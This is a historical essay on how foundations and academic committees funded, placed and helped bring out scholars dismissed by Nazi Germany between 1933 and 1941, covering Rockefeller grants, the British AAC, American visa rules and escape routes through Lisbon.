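According to a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report from the time, the High Commissioner's office said in about 1935 that academic committees in many countries had raised some $1,000,000 over two years, and that the Rockefeller Foundation had appropriated $340,000. It is unclear whether the million included the Rockefeller money. If it did, the foundation supplied about a third of the total raised for these scholars; if it did not, the share was about a quarter.

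Better figures exist for the foundation's later spending. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Exiled Scholars in 11 Countries Aided by Rockefeller Foundation* gives the total to the end of 1936, and the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1937* (1937) gives the total a year later. A Rockefeller Foundation timeline puts the final sum at $1.5 million over more than two decades, although the foundation's archive center dates the last aid to 1945.

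| Up to | Total granted | Scholars | Average per scholar |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1936 | $532,181 | 151 | $3,524 |
| End of 1937 | $566,611 | 152 | $3,728 |
| End of both programmes | about $1.5 million | 303 | about $5,000 |

The foundation paid toward the salaries of 17 scholars in 1937, but the total number it had helped rose by only one that year, so at least 16 of them must have been people it was already helping. By its fifth year, the Special Research Aid Fund had almost stopped taking on new scholars, although the foundation estimated that Germany had dismissed at least 2,000 teachers and researchers.

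The foundation was not short of money in 1937. It allocated $34,350 of the $50,000 it had set aside for the fund that year, appropriated $150,000 toward a museum in Athens for finds from the ancient Agora, and valued its securities at $172 million. But it made a grant only when a university asked for a particular scholar and seemed likely to keep him, and few new requests that year met that condition. Grants increased after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, and about sixty more scholars received them before the fund closed.

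The table leaves out some Rockefeller help. Siegmund-Schultze's *Rockefeller Philanthropy and Mathematical Emigration between World Wars* (2015) reports that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, for instance, had support from other Rockefeller funds. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Saving European Intellectuals* reports that during the war many officers began diverting other foundation funds once they realized they were making life-and-death decisions. If so, the officers found the programme's rules too narrow even while their superiors were defending them.

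### What a grant was worth

In its first year the AAC spent nearly £12,000 and paid maintenance grants directly to 49 scholars. The average grant can't have been more than £245, or roughly $1,200 at the usual mid-1930s rate of about five dollars to the pound, and it was lower if the £12,000 included office costs. A grant for a full year may have been larger, since some scholars must have started partway through.

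The 17 scholars the Rockefeller Foundation was funding in 1937 received an average of $2,020 each, through their universities. The foundation typically paid half the salary, so if these grants were for one year, the scholars were earning about $4,000 a year. The foundation's half alone was more than an AAC grant.

The difference partly reflects what each grant paid for. An AAC grant covered a scholar's living costs while they worked in someone else's laboratory, while a Rockefeller grant helped to pay for a faculty post. The $4,000 for one American post could have maintained three scholars in Britain on AAC grants, but they would still have had no job at the end of the year.

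The New School's plan for the refugees of 1940 had a similar budget. Its director, Alvin Johnson, expected to bring in more than 100 scholars with close to $500,000 in grants from Rockefeller, the Carnegie Corporation and other foundations, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Over 100 Refugee Scholars to Be Helped by Funds Here*. That was just under $5,000 each. The Rockefeller programme required a post of at least two years, so each scholar would have had about $2,500 a year before travel costs.

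American grants normally ran for two years at most. Siegmund-Schultze lists 21 mathematicians who received Rockefeller emergency money in the United States, and gives the first and last year of support for 13 of them. Seven of those 13 received two years of support, including Emmy Noether (1933–1935) and Richard Courant (1934–1936). Alfred Tarski and Antoni Zygmund received one year each.

The other four had support for longer: Hans Lewy for four years, Otto Szász for six, the statistician Emil Gumbel for eight and Otto Neugebauer, a historian of mathematics, for nine. Gumbel spent part of that time in Lyon and Neugebauer part of it in Copenhagen. Siegmund-Schultze explains that the foundation wanted to protect its earlier investments in European science. It supported some refugees in Europe for as long as politics allowed, and generally did not finance long-term appointments in the United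 States. So the two-year limit was a policy that the foundation applied to most people and relaxed for a few.

How much a field received also depended on the American job market. The emergency programmes spent 37 percent of their money on social scientists and 24 percent on natural scientists. Siegmund-Schultze attributes the gap to mathematics and the sciences being more international than the social sciences, which made refugee mathematicians and scientists more likely to compete with young Americans for the same jobs.

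### How the parties shared one salary

The Rockefeller Foundation often worked behind the scenes, providing matching funds for appointments at colleges and universities, sometimes alongside the Emergency Committee's money. In May 1933, for example, the Princeton mathematician Oswald Veblen discussed with the committee a scheme for about 25 colleagues, in which the foundation and a group of wealthy Jewish donors would match the committee's contribution.

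For example, suppose that in 1936 a university agrees to employ a refugee for two years at a salary of $4,000, an estimate based on the 1937 grants. The foundation pays half, and the committee and the university each pay a quarter.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 if the university keeps the scholar | Year 3 if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Emergency Committee | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 | 0 |
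| University | $1,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 0 |
| The scholar receives | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | 0 |

In this example, the foundation pays $4,000 over two years, close to its actual average of $3,728 per scholar at the end of 1937. The university's bill quadruples in the third year. For one of the "honorary chairs" of 1933, which outsiders were to fund entirely, the bill would rise from nothing to $4,000 when the outside money ended. Generous initial terms thus made it easier for a university to accept a scholar but harder to keep them after the grant ran out.

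If the university did not keep the scholar, the foundation and the committee had together spent $6,000 on a two-year visit, and they would have to pay again or turn away somebody they had already judged worth saving. This is why the Rockefeller officers wanted a strong probability of permanent employment before they paid. The Emergency Committee had a related problem with its oldest scholars, and toward the end of the war one of its subcommittees was considering whether the committee could provide pensions for them after it dissolved.

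The university took the least risk, because it had paid only a quarter of the scholar's salary and could let him go without owing anything. To keep him, it had to find a full salary in a Depression budget and justify the choice to Americans who wanted the job.

Scholars bore most of the risk of losing their posts when a grant ended. Candidates for either American programme usually had to be between 30 and 60, so a man who received a two-year grant at 59 and then lost his post was usually too old to apply again. In Britain a scholar could lose the right to stay as well as the income.

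The foundation could have protected scholars better by requiring a binding promise of a permanent job, but fewer universities would have applied. Instead it required only a strong probability of one, which left the university free to change its mind. Even so, the foundation reported at the end of 1937 that the great majority of its scholars had found permanent posts. That is a good record, though the foundation had chosen the cases that seemed most likely to lead to permanent posts.

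### Why the money went through hosts

In its annual report for 1937 the foundation said it had been "unable to assist individual scholars directly" and dealt only with institutions, in response to their requests. This was a choice, since the foundation did fund other individuals. In the same year it gave the writer Louis Adamic $3,000 to collect material on immigrant communities, and it ran a large programme of personal fellowships.

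The fellowships suggest why it did not. In the 1920s an older Rockefeller board paid for more than 500 fellowships in science and agriculture, mostly for about a year. According to Siegmund-Schultze, an unpublished rule required fellows to have a job to return to at home. A scholar dismissed by the Nazi state had no such job, so a fellowship might have become an open-ended allowance. The foundation looked for the same security abroad, in a university that would probably keep the scholar.

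American visa law also favored appointments over private allowances, because a scholar could not get a non-quota visa without a teaching post. An appointment also gave a refugee a title, a department and colleagues who could recommend him for the next job. AAC grantees, by contrast, depended on the goodwill of whoever had given them a place to work.

Avoiding resentment was probably the most pressing reason in America. In January 1934 Bernard Sachs, who chaired the physicians' committee, told Warburg that he planned to do this by placing refugees only in new, full-time research positions and paying their small stipends from sources that the institutions could not otherwise have used. The "honorary chairs" had rested on the same reasoning. Sachs was writing to a donor, so he had a strong reason to make the scheme sound harmless.

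Some people thought the universities should not have to deal with the refugee problem at all. In January 1936 Courant wrote to the physicist James Franck about a speech by Max Mason, a former president of the foundation. Mason had welcomed the New School because it could solve the refugee problem outside the ordinary American universities. Courant had known Mason in Göttingen and had hoped for more from him. He concluded that there was resistance everywhere and that people in responsible positions felt they had to go along with it.

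Paying scholars through their hosts also spared the Rockefeller Foundation from turning people down. In July 1940, Appleget feared that rejected scholars would resent the foundation, but this was hardly a risk under the 1933 rules. A university would ask for one chemist, and the foundation never had to refuse the chemists nobody asked for.

The arrangement hurt those chemists. An applicant without a host could expect almost nothing from either American funder, because the funders would not pay until a university had asked, and many universities would not consider a refugee until they knew who would pay. Well-known scholars could escape this deadlock because somebody abroad wanted them badly enough to start a correspondence, but an assistant from Breslau with three good papers usually could not.

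Candidates normally had to have held a regular academic post within the two years before they applied, so someone dismissed in 1933 who was still looking for a host in 1936 had missed the limit, however good their work was.

The physicians' committee partly solved this problem by keeping a central card file on refugee doctors, which hospitals and institutes could search before any money was offered, and then financing the doctors they picked. It placed 225 physicians between 1934 and 1942. From 1936, the printed *List of Displaced German Scholars* gave institutions a similar way to find academics, but without the promise of money that came with the card file.

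### The AAC runs short

The AAC had avoided much of this trouble by paying scholars directly. In its first year it found places for 178 people in Britain and paid 49 of them from its own funds. These 49 had an income without having to persuade a university to employ them, but they depended completely on the council's next fundraising appeal.

By May 1934 the council had raised £13,223 in subscriptions and spent nearly £12,000. It had a little over £1,200 left, enough for five or six weeks at the first year's rate of spending. Most of the places it had found were temporary research posts on maintenance grants, and it announced that it might not be able to renew some of them for a second year. Unless more money came in, the grants would have to stop and the scholars would have to leave Britain.

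The council argued that the scholars would then be worse off than when it had first helped them, because other European countries could offer less help, or even refuge, than a year earlier. The argument was sound, even though fund-raising appeals tend to stress the worst outcome. A scholar who might have found a post in Paris or Amsterdam in the summer of 1933 had spent the year in Manchester while other people filled those openings.

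The AAC could have guarded against this by helping fewer people for longer. The same £12,000 would have supported about 24 scholars for two years each, and the council would have known in 1933 that it could keep its commitments. But it would have turned away 25 people in the first months. Nobody knew then how long the persecution would last, and many expected it to pass, so helping more people for less time would have seemed more reasonable than it does now. The subscriptions continued, and the council had raised £100,000 by 1939, although each year's grants still depended on what donors gave.

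American hosts gave scholars some protection when their grants ended. A university that had hosted a scholar on an Emergency Committee grant had worked with him for two years and might want to keep him, whereas a laboratory hosting a scholar on an AAC grant had never paid him anything and might not have the money to start. The British method got scholars started more quickly, but the American one gave them a better chance of staying.

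### The American Academy for Jewish Research

The American Academy for Jewish Research, which ran fellowships for refugee scholars in Jewish studies, had little money and very few possible hosts, and it found fundraising harder than it had expected. It hoped for Rockefeller support for its first fellow, the legal historian Guido Kisch, but did not get it. It then turned to the Emergency Committee, and the two formed a partnership that lasted throughout the war, as AAJR's *Partnership with the Emergency Committee in Aid of Displaced Foreign Scholars* recounts.

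The Emergency Committee also had trouble raising enough money, so the partnership stayed smaller than either side wanted. Edward R. Murrow tried to use his personal influence to expand it. In a bitter letter to a Jewish colleague in Germany, he blamed the "politics and wire-pulling" that the American bureaucracy required of anyone who wanted to help refugees.

Sharing costs made sense for both because the academy's scholars could judge a Talmudist's work, which the officers of a general committee could not, and the committee had better access to the foundations. But a joint grant required both to have money at the same time, and each had to find its share for a field in which few American universities offered posts.

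The academy's most unusual step was to create an AAJR Non-Resident Research Fellowship for scholars who had not come to the United States. Victor Aptowitzer and Samuel Krauss, both Talmud scholars, held it. Fellows did not need an American university or visa, and they took no job that an American might have wanted. For elderly specialists whom no university was likely to hire, this may have been the only kind of grant available. It gave them an income and a reason to go on working, but it did not help them get out of danger.

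## Finding posts and making them permanent

Grants normally ran out after a year or two, and by then a scholar needed a post that a university would pay for itself. The committees usually looked first for a temporary place where the scholar could go on working, then for a permanent one, often in another country.

### How a placement came about

Universities first had to learn who was available. On 8 July 1933 the mathematician Oswald Veblen, of the new Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, sent Stephen Duggan a list of 27 dismissed scholars with their whereabouts and fields. He sent several more lists within days, according to a magazine article excerpted in Witherell's *A Beacon of Hope* (2020), a history of scholar rescue at Duggan's Institute of International Education. The AAC's staff thought their central register in London had saved the committees much duplicated effort and helped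 them choose the best available candidate for an opening.

The committees then needed universities to invite the scholars. The AAC suggested that British universities take displaced scholars as "research guests". The Emergency Committee offered American universities outside money for salaries, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Emergency Committee Seeks to Place Ousted German Scholars Here* reported. Neither approach required a university to have a vacancy.

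In January 1936 Walter Kotschnig began a two-month tour of the United States to explain the German dismissals and look for openings. Malherek reports mixed results, including a request for scholars who were "only remotely Jewish". Kotschnig went on to write hundreds of letters for refugees, but in 1939 he admitted that he did not know whether he had placed any of them. He was probably being modest, but credit was hard to assign. A placement might involve a former teacher, two committees, a foundation and a head of department, any of whom could claim it.

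Placing a scholar also meant matching their field to an opening. Princeton was the first university to offer the Emergency Committee places. Luther Eisenhart, the chairman of its mathematics department, wrote to Duggan with possible openings in nine subjects, from art and archaeology to theoretical physics. The committee eventually supported 15 scholars at the university or the Institute for Advanced Study. Other matches required retraining. In Belgium, a refugee doctor could take a three-month course in tropical medicine and enter the colonial medical service in the Congo.

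Visiting in person also helped scholars find posts. Walter Adams told the Oxford meeting of November 1937 that nobody could place refugees in American industry unless they were already in the country. The SPSL therefore paid for some scholars to visit the United States, covering the return passage and three months' living costs. Professor C. S. Gibson, one of the society's honorary secretaries, said most of them found academic or industrial posts as a result. The society presumably sent people with good prospects, so the visits would have worked less well if it had sent every scholar registered with it. Still, a three-month visit cost much less than a grant for a year or more.

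Fritz Demuth, who chaired the Notgemeinschaft, visited the United States in the spring of 1937, hoping to set up an office that would find refugees jobs in industry. Every committee he visited advised against it. They thought the office would make enemies in industry, as the earlier placements had in the universities, and that the refugees would do better to look for jobs themselves.

### Simpson and Murrow

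Esther Simpson gave up a better-paid job in Geneva to join the AAC's office in July 1933. She handled applications and references and approached institutions in Britain, the Commonwealth and the United States, writing tens of thousands of letters over her career. Scientists were the easiest to place. Scholars of law, history and art history were harder because their subjects varied more from one country to another. The difficulty also depended on the country, and in 1937 Simon Flexner thought American universities might still have room for art historians when they had none for mathematicians.

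In their memorandum for the Oxford meeting, now at the University at Albany, the SPSL's staff concluded that successful placements had usually come from "intensely individualized casework". A dean could learn of a chemist from a printed list, but someone still had to find out whether the chemist could lecture in English, whether his wife would move to Canada and what his referees really thought of him. The work was therefore slow and depended heavily on a few people who knew the files.

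Edward R. Murrow, then in his mid-twenties, managed the Emergency Committee's work in New York from 1933 until he left for the broadcaster CBS in the autumn of 1935. Witherell credits him with finding places for refugee professors, coordinating their arrangements and securing the money. The London memorandum, however, describes the Emergency Committee as "not a place-finding organisation".

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The memorandum gives the formal rule that the committee paid only after a university had chosen a scholar. Murrow could still answer a university's enquiries and handle everything after it had made its choice. Witherell's book is also the Institute's own history and plays up the role of a famous employee.

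A committee that waited for universities to act depended on their interest, and Murrow found little. Wilson College's *Edward R. Murrow* quotes his complaints about "the general indifference of the university world" and a tendency to treat the dismissals as a Jewish problem. He blamed this partly on antisemitism, which he thought was increasing rapidly in America.

The committee later became less passive. Gabrielle Simon Edgcomb reported in the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin* (1989) that the committee had sent the same letter to at least seven historically Black colleges, suggesting that they take refugee scholars. It was still sending the letter in 1941, several years after the first refugees began teaching at such colleges.

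### How many the AAC placed

The AAC had found places for 389 people by May 1934, 178 in the British Isles and 211 abroad, according to a newspaper article on Papers Past that summarized the council's first annual report. London took 67, Cambridge 31, Oxford 17 and Manchester 16. Abroad, 58 were in the United States, 33 in Turkey, 26 in the Netherlands and 11 in France. Most of the posts were temporary.

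The figure of 389 for the first year was probably never a count of the AAC's own placements. Malherek writes that the AAC placed "more than three hundred" scholars in less than three years, and the total could not have fallen. Rutherford wrote in *The Wandering Scholars*, an article for *The Times* when the report came out, that of 1,202 displaced teachers "only 389 are known to have found even temporary places elsewhere".

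On this reading, the 389 were all the scholars the AAC knew had a place, whoever had arranged it. They would include the group in Turkey, for whom the Notgemeinschaft had negotiated, and scholars whom American universities had invited with the Emergency Committee's money. The 300 would then be only those the AAC itself had helped to place. If the 300 included all 178 guests in the British Isles, the council added between 100 and 200 more over the next two years. Nobody at the time seems to have explained the difference, and the newspaper credited the council with all 389.

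### Why fellowships were only an emergency measure

Rutherford called temporary grants "only the emergency policy of the council". He thought they kept a scholar in touch with research, gave him time to publish and learn a new language, and put him among colleagues who would help him look for a permanent post. But he considered the grants justified only so far as they led back to an independent living.

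There were practical reasons for this view. The council was nearly out of money and depended on the sympathy of British academics. Guests who stayed for years on charity would have strained that sympathy, and those who competed for regular posts would have strained it more.

So the AAC looked abroad, with correspondents and investigators in the British Empire, Russia, China, Japan and South America. It hoped that invitations from these places would lead to permanent jobs. Rutherford expected the problem to "solve itself" as universities learned how good the scholars were, as long as somebody supported them for the next two years.

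Two years was too short for many of the displaced scholars. Rutherford's argument worked best for people who already had a reputation and only needed to become known abroad. A 30-year-old philosopher with one article had no reputation yet, and the post he wanted might not exist in any country whose language he could teach in.

### The stocktaking of 1935

The High Commissioner for refugees published a pamphlet on the committees' first two years, which the Jewish Telegraphic Agency summarized. It seems to be the report that SPSL staff later described as covering the work up to March 1935. By then, about 650 scholars had left Germany. Of these, 248 had permanent posts and 336 had temporary facilities for study or research, though the summary later gives the second number as 366. That leaves about 66 with neither, or about 36 if the later number is right.

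Most of those in temporary places were younger men and women without an international reputation. Many worked in subjects such as philosophy and classics, which had fewer openings abroad than the natural sciences. Several committees on the Continent doubted that they could go on supporting their guests. The AAC therefore proposed to:

- continue its information service and its search for openings;
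- support about seventy scholars with grants for up to two more years;
- create twenty research fellowships, initially for three years, for the most distinguished or promising of its guests;
- pay for short lecture courses in Britain by dismissed scholars who could still support themselves in Germany.

The council called this a manageable task. By November 1937 it had established four of the twenty fellowships, through a separate trust. Each paid £450 a year for three years, while ordinary grants were shorter and paid a married scholar £250 a year. The SPSL was still supporting 80 scholars directly or indirectly, more than the council had planned for in 1935, though some of them had probably arrived since then.

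The situation on the Continent had also worsened. The original French committee had disappeared after its leading member, Sylvain Lévi, died, although a new one started in 1936. The Dutch fund had merged with general refugee relief. The Scandinavian committees kept supporting the scholars they already had but could not take more.

Even so, more scholars had found permanent posts:

| Date | Permanent | Temporary |
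|---|---|---|
| May 1934 | A minority of 389 | Most of 389 |
| March 1935 | 248 of about 650 who had left Germany (38 percent) | 336 or 366 |
| November 1937 | 60 percent of those who had left Germany | Almost all the rest |

The permanent share rose while scholars were still leaving Germany, which suggests that many temporary places led to lasting ones. Some of the scholars were eminent enough to have found posts anyway, so the rise does not prove that the grants made the difference. The committees also defined "permanent" broadly, as the fate of the posts in Turkey and Latin America showed.

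### Three kinds of host

Refugees went to established universities, to new institutions that hired them in groups, and to small colleges that the eminent rarely considered.

| Host | Scholars taken | How long they stayed |
|---|---|---|
| Universities in the British Isles | 178 by May 1934 | Most came as guests on short grants |
| New School, New York | 14 at its opening in October 1933 | Members of a regular faculty, with no fixed end to the scheme |
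| Istanbul University | Over 30 by 1934, 40 by 1935, over 60 by 1937 | The committees counted them as permanent in 1935, but a government official attacked them in print by 1937 |
| Historically Black colleges, United States | 30 who began between 1934 and 1945, and 20 later | Half of the first 30 stayed five years or less, and seven stayed more than ten |

#### Established universities

An established university could offer laboratories, libraries and colleagues in the same field, and if it appointed a refugee, the post was likely to last. The physicist Felix Bloch went to Stanford in 1934 at the invitation of the head of its physics department and was still a Stanford professor when he won the Nobel Prize in 1952. Swedish universities gave chairs to the philosopher Ernst Cassirer and the psychologist David Katz. Denmark had absorbed ten scholars by 1937, including the chemist George de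 Hevesy.

But these universities took few people each, and the law sometimes stopped them from taking more. French state posts, including university posts, were open only to citizens by birth or people who had been naturalized for ten years. In Belgium the University of Ghent made the pharmacologist Hans Handovsky an assistant and later head of a department, for two years. Liège took three refugees as temporary assistants. Two went into industry and one got a permanent assistantship.

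The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation with a fund for the British Empire, paid universities in the British Dominions the travel costs and first two years' full salary of any displaced scholar they appointed. By November 1937 it had made only eleven such grants, although the appointments cost the universities nothing at first.

American universities had more places but became less willing to fill them. Simon Flexner reported that mathematics had already reached saturation in 1937. The historian Karen Greenberg, speaking at a conference described in the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin*, cited a poll from the late 1930s suggesting that universities were "fed up" with refugee appointments. Established universities were the best hosts for scholars they already wanted, but were unlikely to take others.

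#### New institutions that took groups

A new institution had few existing staff to resent the newcomers, and one negotiation could place dozens of scholars. The New School's University in Exile became its Graduate Faculty of Political and Social Science, and over the years the Emergency Committee made the school 21 grants for refugee professors. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that Alvin Johnson also expected to take some of the scholars who arrived during the war. Refugees there taught in English but worked with fellow refugees.

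Istanbul took more people. The Turkish government was reorganizing the university in 1933, and the Notgemeinschaft negotiated posts there for German scholars. The 1935 stocktaking counted forty scholars as permanently settled in Istanbul and eighteen at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, together almost a quarter of all the permanent posts that dismissed scholars had found by then.

In 1934 Rutherford thought that projects for new or expanded universities in Russia, Persia and Brazil showed that group settlement could work. By 1937 SPSL staff wrote that group settlement had proved impossible, with a few exceptions. They named Istanbul, the New School and the Warburg Institute, an art-historical library that had moved from Hamburg to London.

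Scholars invited by a government could lose their posts if the government later turned against them. Demuth told the Oxford meeting that a prominent official had recently attacked the German scholars in the leading Turkish newspaper. In Ecuador, twelve refugee scholars had worked under 25 ministers of education and four presidents since their appointment. The president of Panama had invited twelve more, and his successor disapproved of them for that reason. Some had already lost their posts.

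Demuth concluded that scholars could expect permanent positions only in countries with an "old established culture". This was too sweeping, since he also reported that no German specialists had lost their posts in Colombia or Chile. Germany had old universities, and it had just dismissed a fifth of its academics. In all these failures, the post depended on a politician's favour.

Some scholars also failed to learn the local language. When Professor G. Liljestrand of Sweden asked Demuth whether this was why certain distant countries could not absorb them, Demuth said it might be, and that he urged scholars to make every effort. A refugee at the New School who improved his English could use it to apply elsewhere in America, whereas good Turkish was useful only in Turkey.

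#### Small and historically Black colleges

Edgcomb identified about fifty German-speaking refugees who taught at historically Black colleges, which educated Black Americans, whom segregation kept out of most southern universities. She looked for an organization that had arranged these appointments but found only the Emergency Committee's letter, word of mouth and informal referrals.

The colleges offered regular teaching posts, and some let refugees build their own programs. At Hampton Institute in Virginia, the Viennese art teacher Viktor Lowenfeld turned the industrial arts department into an art department. One of his students, John Biggers, gave up plumbing to study with him and became a well-known painter. Edgcomb describes the refugees' reception as cordial and their effect on students as almost always good. She also found that conditions were sometimes poor, and that the refugees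 had to live in a segregated region of a country that was already foreign to them.

Only a minority stayed for many years. Edgcomb's list gives the dates of nearly every appointment, and 30 of the 50 people on it began by 1945. Of these 30, ten left Black colleges within about three years, but 25 stayed longer than the two years that a normal American grant covered. The philosopher Ernst Manasse taught at what is now North Carolina Central University from 1939 to 1973, and Wolfgang Seiferth taught German and Russian at Howard University in Washington from 1937 to 1968.

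The list does not show why people left. Some must have moved to better-paid posts, which would make the college a successful first step for them. Only six of the 50 refugees had started before 1939, though, and by then the committees had been looking for hosts for six years.

Scholars at other small colleges either moved on to jobs elsewhere or stayed. Theodor von Brand, a specialist in tropical diseases, worked at Barat College of the Sacred Heart and at Johns Hopkins with the Emergency Committee's support, then had a long career at the National Institutes of Health. The mathematician Hilda Geiringer became professor and head of department at Wheaton College in Massachusetts. Small colleges could rarely offer a research laboratory or graduate students. But an unknown scholar was more likely to get a teaching job at one of them than at Harvard, and American visa law required a teaching job.

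### When a placement failed

Few scholars were left with nothing as soon as a grant ended. More often the Emergency Committee renewed the grant, which postponed the problem of finding a permanent post. Renewal worked for one scholar, who still had his position in 1945 when he thanked the committee for paying for it during "the first four crucial years", twice its normal limit. But by 1937 the committee planned to continue supporting only grantees who were likely to find a post soon, and to make no grants to new people. Under that policy, the scholars who had waited longest without an offer were the first to lose support.

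Many scholars had to move again. Geiringer left Germany in 1934 and taught in Belgium and then Turkey. Brussels gave temporary help to a mathematician recorded as Hilda Pollaczek, almost certainly Geiringer under her married name. She reached the United States in 1939 and got her post at Wheaton in 1944. Ten scholars had settled in Denmark, but another twelve could stay only temporarily, and the Danish committee had already helped some refugees move on to Sweden.

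Others lost posts that had looked secure. By 1937 refugees in Spain, the Soviet Union and China had become refugees for a second time. Demuth had just heard that Chinese technical colleges had dismissed four scholars he had placed. The committees had to find new posts for these people, who now had more gaps in their careers and often fewer countries left to try.

Some scholars found work outside scholarship. The Danish committee retrained several lawyers for farming, so they lost their profession. Flexner advised refugee scientists visiting America to accept non-academic posts, and Demuth thought American universities could still take people in subordinate positions. A chemist who joined a company's research department had not necessarily lost status, and many would have preferred such a job to a third temporary fellowship.

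Families also made sacrifices. Sibylle Quack, who studied women in the emigration, told the German Historical Institute's conference that the wives and sisters of refugee historians often had their own academic careers and tended to give them up. Many supported their families at first as domestic servants or housekeepers. Eleanor Alexander, the widow of the historian Paul Alexander, said she had taken such jobs to support them both. The committees would have counted a woman like her only if she had applied in her own right.

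## Visas, war and bringing scholars out

A scholar with a post and a grant to pay for it still had to cross borders. Until the war, the main obstacle to reaching the United States was getting a visa from an American consul. From the summer of 1940, scholars on the Continent also had to get out of defeated France and find a ship. Meanwhile, the British government interned hundreds of scholars who had already reached Britain.

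### The non-quota visa

The Immigration Act of 1924 capped how many people could immigrate to the United States each year from any one European country. Section 4(d) exempted ministers of religion and professors who were coming to continue their vocation, along with the wives and unmarried children under 18 who came with them.

Leff, the historian of American universities and the refugees, described how officials applied this provision in an interview with Inside Higher Ed. A scholar had to get through roughly these steps:

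1. An American college or university appointed the scholar for at least one year. Officials sometimes asked for two.
2. The scholar applied to an American consul, who had great discretion over visas.
3. The consul looked at the scholar's past. He had to have been a professor at an institution that the State Department accepted, to have taught in a classroom there, and to have taught continuously for the two years before he emigrated.
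4. The consul looked at the new post, which also had to involve classroom teaching.
5. The consul could still refuse the applicant on general grounds, for example as a security risk.

The last step, getting a U.S. visa, became harder after war broke out in 1939. The State Department told consuls to examine every applicant with the greatest care, and applicants had to supply "moral affidavits" vouching for their identity and good conduct, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *United States Immigration and Refugee Law, 1921–1980*.

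The classroom requirement excluded researchers and librarians, however distinguished. It also conflicted with a plan by the New York physicians' committee to place refugee doctors only in new research positions. A doctor in such a position could not get a non-quota visa because he would not be teaching.

Officials also refused to count teaching at some European institutions, including Berlin's Jewish seminary. This hurt scholars of Jewish studies, who had few other places to teach, and scholars who had found work at the seminary after German universities dismissed them.

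Leff blames the officials' xenophobia and antisemitism, and the discretion that let them act on both. Some officials particularly disliked German professors. In 1933 George Messersmith, the American consul in Berlin, called the German professor "a very different type of man" from his American counterpart. Officials tended to assume that these professors were socialists or communists who would indoctrinate students.

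The 1924 act required two years' continuous work as a professor before the application, so prejudice does not explain every test. But the act did not mention people whose own government had stopped them from teaching, and officials could have argued that such a gap should not count. The act also named seminaries among the institutions whose professors qualified, so excluding the one in Berlin was the officials' choice.

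### Dismissed in 1933, refused in 1935

The two-year test was hardest on the people the Nazi state dismissed first. Suppose a historian gave his last lecture in February 1933, lost his post that April, and received an offer from an American college in September 1935. The consul would ask about his teaching in the previous two years, and he would have done none. Even if the offer had come in the spring of 1934, he would have taught for only about one of the previous two years, so his teaching would still not have been continuous.

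Under a strict reading of Section 4(d), the thousand or so academics whom Becker and colleagues traced as dismissed in 1933 or 1934 could use it only if they left almost at once or found teaching elsewhere. Professors exempted from dismissal in 1933 also had an advantage with American consuls, because one who lectured until the end of 1935 could still show two unbroken years of teaching when he applied.

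A dismissed scholar could restart the two years by teaching at a foreign university, as the forty Germans in Istanbul were doing by 1935. A scholar on an AAC grant usually could not, because the grant paid him to do research in somebody else's laboratory. The British grants kept people in scholarship, but the longer a grantee went without teaching, the weaker his case for this visa became.

Between 1933 and 1941, when most emigration from Europe ended, 944 people received visas under Section 4(d), or about 105 a year. The figure leaves out spouses and children, according to *WWII's Refugee Academics and the Myth of a Welcoming American Academy*, a review of Leff's book in The Nation.

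Besides these 944, other scholars reached America on ordinary quota visas. Nobody knows how many, because the immigration service did not record the professions of quota immigrants. Leff offers her number as a sign of the trend, not a definitive count.

About 200,000 refugees from Nazi Europe entered the United States between 1933 and 1945, although the immigration quotas would have allowed about 550,000. Officials kept the number down by refusing people they expected to become a public charge or a security threat. Applicants filled all or most of the quota places only in 1938 and 1939, and the non-quota visa mattered most in those years. A scholar dismissed in 1933 who was still looking for a way out after Kristallnacht therefore faced a long queue for a quota visa and lacked the recent teaching needed for a non-quota one.

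Leff thinks that thousands more professors could have come under Section 4(d). Consuls were partly responsible for keeping them out, but each visa also required a university willing to appoint the scholar. Even if all 335 of the Emergency Committee's scholars had held non-quota visas, more than 600 other visa holders must have got their appointments without its money. Relaxing the two-year rule would have helped only scholars who had an offer but also had a gap in their teaching.

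### From Paris to Lisbon

The Rockefeller Foundation's Emergency Program began in the summer of 1940, when an American visa was no longer enough to get a scholar out of Europe. The foundation's European staff had worked from Paris until the German occupation closed the office. Two officers, Daniel O'Brien and Alexander Makinsky, moved the work to Lisbon, in neutral Portugal, where ships still left for New York.

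A refugee in France needed a set of papers that depended on one another. Blaufuks's text for a documentary film about Lisbon lists a French exit visa, a Spanish transit visa, a confirmed passage from Lisbon, a visa for a country overseas, and transit visas for any ports on the way. The historian Kaplan (2022) explained in a lecture that Portugal issued only 30-day tourist visas, and only to people who could prove they already had the overseas visa and the ship ticket.

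A scholar therefore had to arrange the journey backwards, starting with the American appointment. That led to an American visa, which he needed for the Portuguese one. Someone in Lisbon also had to book him a berth on a ship he could not yet reach. Then he had to ask the French for permission to leave, which they generally refused. If that took too long, the ship sailed without him and someone had to book another berth.

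Lisbon was crowded with people trying to do the same thing. Portuguese police recorded 43,540 refugees arriving in 1940 and 36,579 leaving, 17,452 of them by sea (British Historical Society of Portugal, 2020). The society thinks these figures may be a significant undercount. On 31 July 1940 Makinsky reported that 20,000 people in the city were ready to go to America, more than the police recorded leaving by sea in the whole year.

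In a letter held by the Rockefeller Archive Center, Makinsky told Alan Gregg that most of the people seeking berths in Lisbon were well off and that practically all of them would pay much more than the official ticket price. Anyone offering only the official price was at a disadvantage, he wrote, and someone like himself, who tried to reserve a berth without paying in full at the time, had no chance. The foundation was rich, so its trouble in Lisbon was probably a lack of ready cash and of authority to pay black-market prices. Philanthropy Roundtable reports that some of the foundation's officials used their own money to complete relocations.

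Blaufuks puts the wait for a passage to New York at one year, which was probably the worst case. In April 1941 Makinsky thought that getting eight places on one boat would take until late autumn, about half a year, and a couple could leave sooner with his help.

### Otto Meyerhof

The physiologist Otto Meyerhof moved to Paris with his family in 1938 after losing his post in Germany. When the Germans reached Paris in 1940, he wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation for help. He had won a Nobel Prize, and within a few weeks, by July, he had a position at the University of Pennsylvania, while other scholars waited years for a post.

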